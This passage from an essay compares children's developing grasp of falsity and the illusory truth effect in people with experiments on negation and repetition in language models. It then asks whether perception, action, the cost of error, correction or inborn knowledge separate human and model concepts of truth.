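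Mascaro and Morin propose that these children have the concept of falsity but are too trusting to use it. Young children know little, so they have little reason to reject what they hear, and they depend on a few caregivers, so distrust would harm them. In the coin game, a trusted adult tells them that the puppet is wrong, so they don't have to become suspicious by themselves. Around age five, children become more wary, perhaps because they spend more time with other children, who have more reason to deceive them than their caregivers do.

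Preschoolers trust some people more than others. In experiments by Pasquini et al. (2007), one person named familiar objects correctly and another made mistakes. When the two later disagreed, preschoolers were more likely to believe the one who had been accurate. This is compatible with the trust explanation, because a child can choose between two people without distrusting both. The coin game shows that many three-year-olds can reason from the falsity of a claim, so a missing concept can't be the whole reason for their mistakes. But the researchers didn't vary how much the children trusted anyone, so the evidence that trust is the reason is less direct.

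We could similarly defend language models by saying that a model that answers "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain may be able to handle negation but have a stronger habit of giving the usual answer. This defense is reasonable only if the ability shows once the obstacle is removed. It does in children, since three-year-olds were right 86% of the time when an adult told them that the puppet was mistaken. For models, the defense works better for reports of belief than for negation. They became much better at reporting a user's false beliefs when told not to check the facts, but they still made many mistakes with negated sentences after researchers kept later layers from favoring familiar word pairs.

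### Repetition as a sign of truth

Adults have a concept of truth if anyone does, yet they often judge truth by signs that have little to do with it. The best-studied example is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a repeated statement as truer than a new one. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, had people rate how interesting they found statements such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". A week later, 51 of them rated the truth of these statements and of new ones from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.49 for repeated statements and 3.76 for new ones. In a second experiment, some statements appeared 27 times. Ratings rose with the number of repetitions, but the largest increase came from the second encounter with a statement.

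*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, it estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would be rated truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect was about the same for true and false statements. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) reports that the effect was still present a month after people first saw the statements.

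People rate a statement as truer after it is repeated, even when they know it is false. For example, repetition raises truth ratings for "The fastest land animal is the leopard" among people who know that it is the cheetah. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, mention research in which even professional fact-checkers were susceptible to this effect.

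The most common explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process information. We process a statement more easily when we have encountered it before, and we mistake this ease for a sign that it is true. Other things that make a statement easier to process, such as a readable font, also make it seem truer. *Truthiness Across the Lifespan* (2022) discusses a similar effect from photographs that are related to a claim but provide no evidence for it. The photograph may help people imagine what the claim describes.

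Another explanation is that reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between its concepts, so the statement seems more coherent the next time. We already associate "student" with "teacher" but not "sailor" with "secretary", for example, and reading a statement that connects a sailor with a secretary strengthens the link between them. Hassan and Barber treat the two explanations as compatible, since stronger links could make a repeated statement easier to process. The coherence account also helps explain why repetition works even when the wording changes. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.63 for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repetitions, but only 16 results involved rewording, and the difference could be due to chance.

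This reliance on associations resembles what probes seem to find in the early layers of language models, where the signal for "Paris is not in France" appears to depend on whether Paris and France are associated. Later layers can take the "not" into account. People can also correct for a misleading sense of truth, but don't always do so.

Repetition is often a reasonable guide to truth. Zajdler and Schnuerch point out that we usually encounter a true claim more often than any one of its many false alternatives. For example, people who are wrong about the capital of Australia don't all name the same city. Small language models trained on mathematics problems similarly came to prefer correct solutions when the errors varied, but not when the errors all followed one false rule. People are likewise vulnerable to a single falsehood that everybody repeats.

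The psychologist Lisa Fazio thinks children learn the link between repetition and truth early. Fazio and Sherry (2020), in *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development*, tested 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. According to *How Repetition Affects What Kids and Adults Believe* (2021), participants listened to a robot called Ruby, who they knew would say some false things, and judged whether each of 24 statements was interesting. About a minute later, they heard those statements again along with 24 new ones and said which were true. All three age groups called repeated statements true more often. Repetition made adults more likely to accept "A wasp is the insect that makes honey", which many preschoolers know is false. *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection* similarly found no difference in the size of the effect between adults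 and children aged 11 to 14.

In Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020), Fazio explains that five-year-olds already use repetition as a cue to truth because repeated statements are generally more likely to be true. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether the habit is learned or inborn, because children under five did not understand the task well enough to take part. Fazio and Sherry also call the effect universal, which goes beyond the evidence, since nearly all the articles that Ye and colleagues reviewed came from Europe or North America.

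Everyone relies on such cues, so relying on them doesn't show that somebody lacks a concept of truth. People don't mean "often repeated" by "true", and their behavior reflects the difference. When experimenters indicated that a statement was false, for example by telling people that its source was unreliable, the illusory truth effect reversed to −0.18 on average, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Asking people to judge whether statements were true when they first read them reduced the effect to 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. People can therefore discount repetition, but usually only when they have a specific reason to doubt the claim or are prompted to think about its truth.

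### Repetition in language models

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 1,000 people and to OpenAI's GPT-3, which they ran 1,000 times to simulate 1,000 participants. Each participant rated statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, and then rated a second set that repeated some of them. GPT-3 retains nothing between prompts, so the researchers included its first ratings in the second prompt.

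Rating a statement for something other than truth led both people and GPT-3 to rate it as more true later. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the increase was 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. The effect disappeared in both when the earlier rating had also been about truth. Neither gave repeated statements higher ratings for interest, importance or cheerfulness.

Newer models don't all behave this way. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure*, used the same 100 statements but told four models to act as social media users. Each model read five short news feeds, all of which contained one particular statement, and then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted to separate the illusory truth effect from mere exposure, the tendency to rate familiar things more highly in general. Repetition changed the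 average ratings by:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion weights) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose the most, and that Qwen shows a mere exposure effect. Even Gemma is less like a person than this suggests, because its ratings for importance and cheerfulness also rose considerably, whereas repetition raised neither rating among people in the earlier study. The models' ratings also depended about as much on the other statements in the feeds as on the statement being rated, so a different simulation might give different results.

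Repeating a claim did not change GPT-5-nano's truth ratings by more than chance would explain. This doesn't show that it grasps truth better than Gemma or people do, since a library database also gives the same answer however often someone asks, and it has no concept of truth. The repetition effect is equally weak evidence that a model lacks the concept, since people show the effect and have the concept. A more informative experiment would give a model a reason to discount a repeated claim, such as an unreliable source, and check whether the model rated it below a new claim, as people did.

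Repetition within a prompt also differs from repetition in training. *CogBias* (2026) compares the illusory truth effect with models' tendency to confidently state false claims that were common in their training text. Repetition in training is closer to a person's experience of hearing a myth for years. GPT-5-nano could be unaffected by a few repeated posts and still state a popular myth from its training data as fact, and the experiment with news feeds would not detect this.

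### Perception and action

Language models also differ from people in how they learn and in what they can do. Griffin and colleagues wrote that whatever knowledge GPT-3 had was "not grounded in direct experience". A child who hears that there is a cookie in the jar can look inside. Over the years she checks many such claims and finds that many are true and many are false.

This matters most on Davidson's theory, because finding the jar empty produces the contrast between what she believed and what is the case. But perception can't be needed every time. In the coin game, the boxes stayed closed and the researchers never told the children where the coin was. The children worked out the answer from what they heard, much as a language model would have to. Adults also learn most of what they know about history or distant countries from other people. Unlike a model trained only on text, though,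 people have many past cases in which they could compare words with things directly.

Perception plays a smaller part in Horwich's theory. On his account, a person understands "true" through her inclination to accept disquotation, which doesn't involve perception. Perception matters indirectly, because people use words such as "white" partly by applying them to what they see. A model that can't do this may understand "Snow is white" less well than we do. It would then also understand "'Snow is white' is true" less well, but because of its weaker understanding of "snow" and "white" rather than of "true".

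On functional accounts, a system with a concept of truth must have a state that responds to truth rather than to something that usually accompanies it. A model that learns only from text has trouble separating truth from what reliable texts agree on, and perception would give it another source of evidence. Many current models accept images, and coding agents can check a claim about a program by running it. These abilities reduce the difference between models and humans, though they cover far fewer situations than human senses do.

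Action matters most for Dennett, because the more ways a system can act on its surroundings, the fewer interpretations of its states will fit everything it does. A child who believes there is a cookie in the jar will reach for it, offer it to a friend, or complain when it is gone. A chatbot that says there is a cookie in the jar can only write more text, though an agent that controls other software can do more. Functional accounts require a state to affect what the system does, and writing an answer counts, so they don't require a body.

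### The cost of being wrong

A person who wrongly believes that the ice on a lake will hold her may fall through it, but a chatbot that wrongly says the ice is safe is not harmed by the mistake. This difference seems important, because false beliefs would be easy to overlook if they never hurt the one who held them.

Children connect falsity with harm early. In *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, children watched a speaker say something false about what an object was. They judged the speaker more harshly when the false claim would make a puppet lose her property than when it would only lead to someone throwing away a paper ball. This concern is relevant to Dummett's view that the aim of making true statements is part of the concept of truth. But the children were judging harm to somebody else. A system could likewise treat falsity as a reason to withdraw a claim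 because the claim might hurt a user, without being vulnerable itself.

Errors do have consequences for a model during training, because they change its weights. Some philosophers think that a state is about whatever it was selected to track, and on their view these changes could determine what a model's states are about, as survival does for animals. Neither process rewards truth directly. Evolution favors beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and some of these may be false, such as the belief that a harmless snake is dangerous. Training favors whatever predicts text or earns a reward. On this kind of theory, it matters how closely each process links success to being right, but not whether mistakes are painful.

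The harm that errors cause matters least in Davidson's and Horwich's accounts. We can understand that a claim about a distant galaxy is false even if the mistake will never harm anyone.

### Correction by other people

Griffin and colleagues also noted that GPT-3 hadn't gained its knowledge through "an error-correcting interaction with a language-using community". Children learn to talk among people who correct them, and they soon correct others. Mascaro and Morin recount that by the age of three, children are more likely to protest at someone who says something false than at someone who gives an order that nobody obeys. In both cases the words don't match what happens, but only the person making the false statement has made a mistake, and three-year-olds seem to have some sense of this difference.

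Davidson holds that the idea of objective truth comes from this exchange. It matters for Price too, because his imaginary community lacks the practice of treating a false claim as a mistake. Horwich and the functional accounts allow correction as one way of learning the concept, but don't make it part of the concept itself.

Developers have added a good deal of correction to training since GPT-3. People judge a model's answers, and programs can check its mathematics. But this correction is mostly one-sided. A person who ranks two answers doesn't usually explain what is wrong with the worse one, and the model can't show that the ranking was mistaken. Users and chatbots do correct each other, but the model's weights normally stay the same afterward. A ranking may also reward accuracy, politeness and agreement all at once, whereas a child can tell whether an adult is correcting her facts or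 her manners. The ranking therefore teaches less about what makes a statement false.

### What children may be born with

People may also start with more inborn understanding than language models do. In *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, Westra (2016) describes a long dispute between nativists, who think much of our understanding of belief is inborn, and empiricists, who think children have to learn it. Nativists explain young children's failures on the standard tests by their limited attention and self-control. Later experiments with infants who could not yet talk seemed to support the nativists.

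The parity argument about parts would hold even if evolution gave newborns a concept of belief, and with it some idea of falsity, because the concept would still depend on neurons that lack it. But an inborn concept would make the human case less useful for predicting what training can produce. If a child only had to learn which words go with a concept she already had, we could not infer much from her learning about whether a network could acquire that concept from text.

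Children seem to have some advantage over language models, since they need far less language. Griffin and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's training text would take thousands of years to read aloud, while three-year-olds can use "not true" after hearing a tiny fraction of that. But this doesn't show that their advantage is an inborn concept of truth. Children also see what people are talking about, choose what to look at, and get answers to their questions, and any of these could reduce the amount of language they need. GPT-3 also learned about law, medicine and programming from the same text, so we can't assume it needed all of that text to learn about truth.

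None of the theories we have considered requires the concept to be inborn. In accounts based on selection, the history of a state matters, but that history can be evolution, learning or training. If children begin with part of the concept, that would help explain why they need so little evidence to acquire the rest, but a model that acquired all of it from text could still have the same concept.
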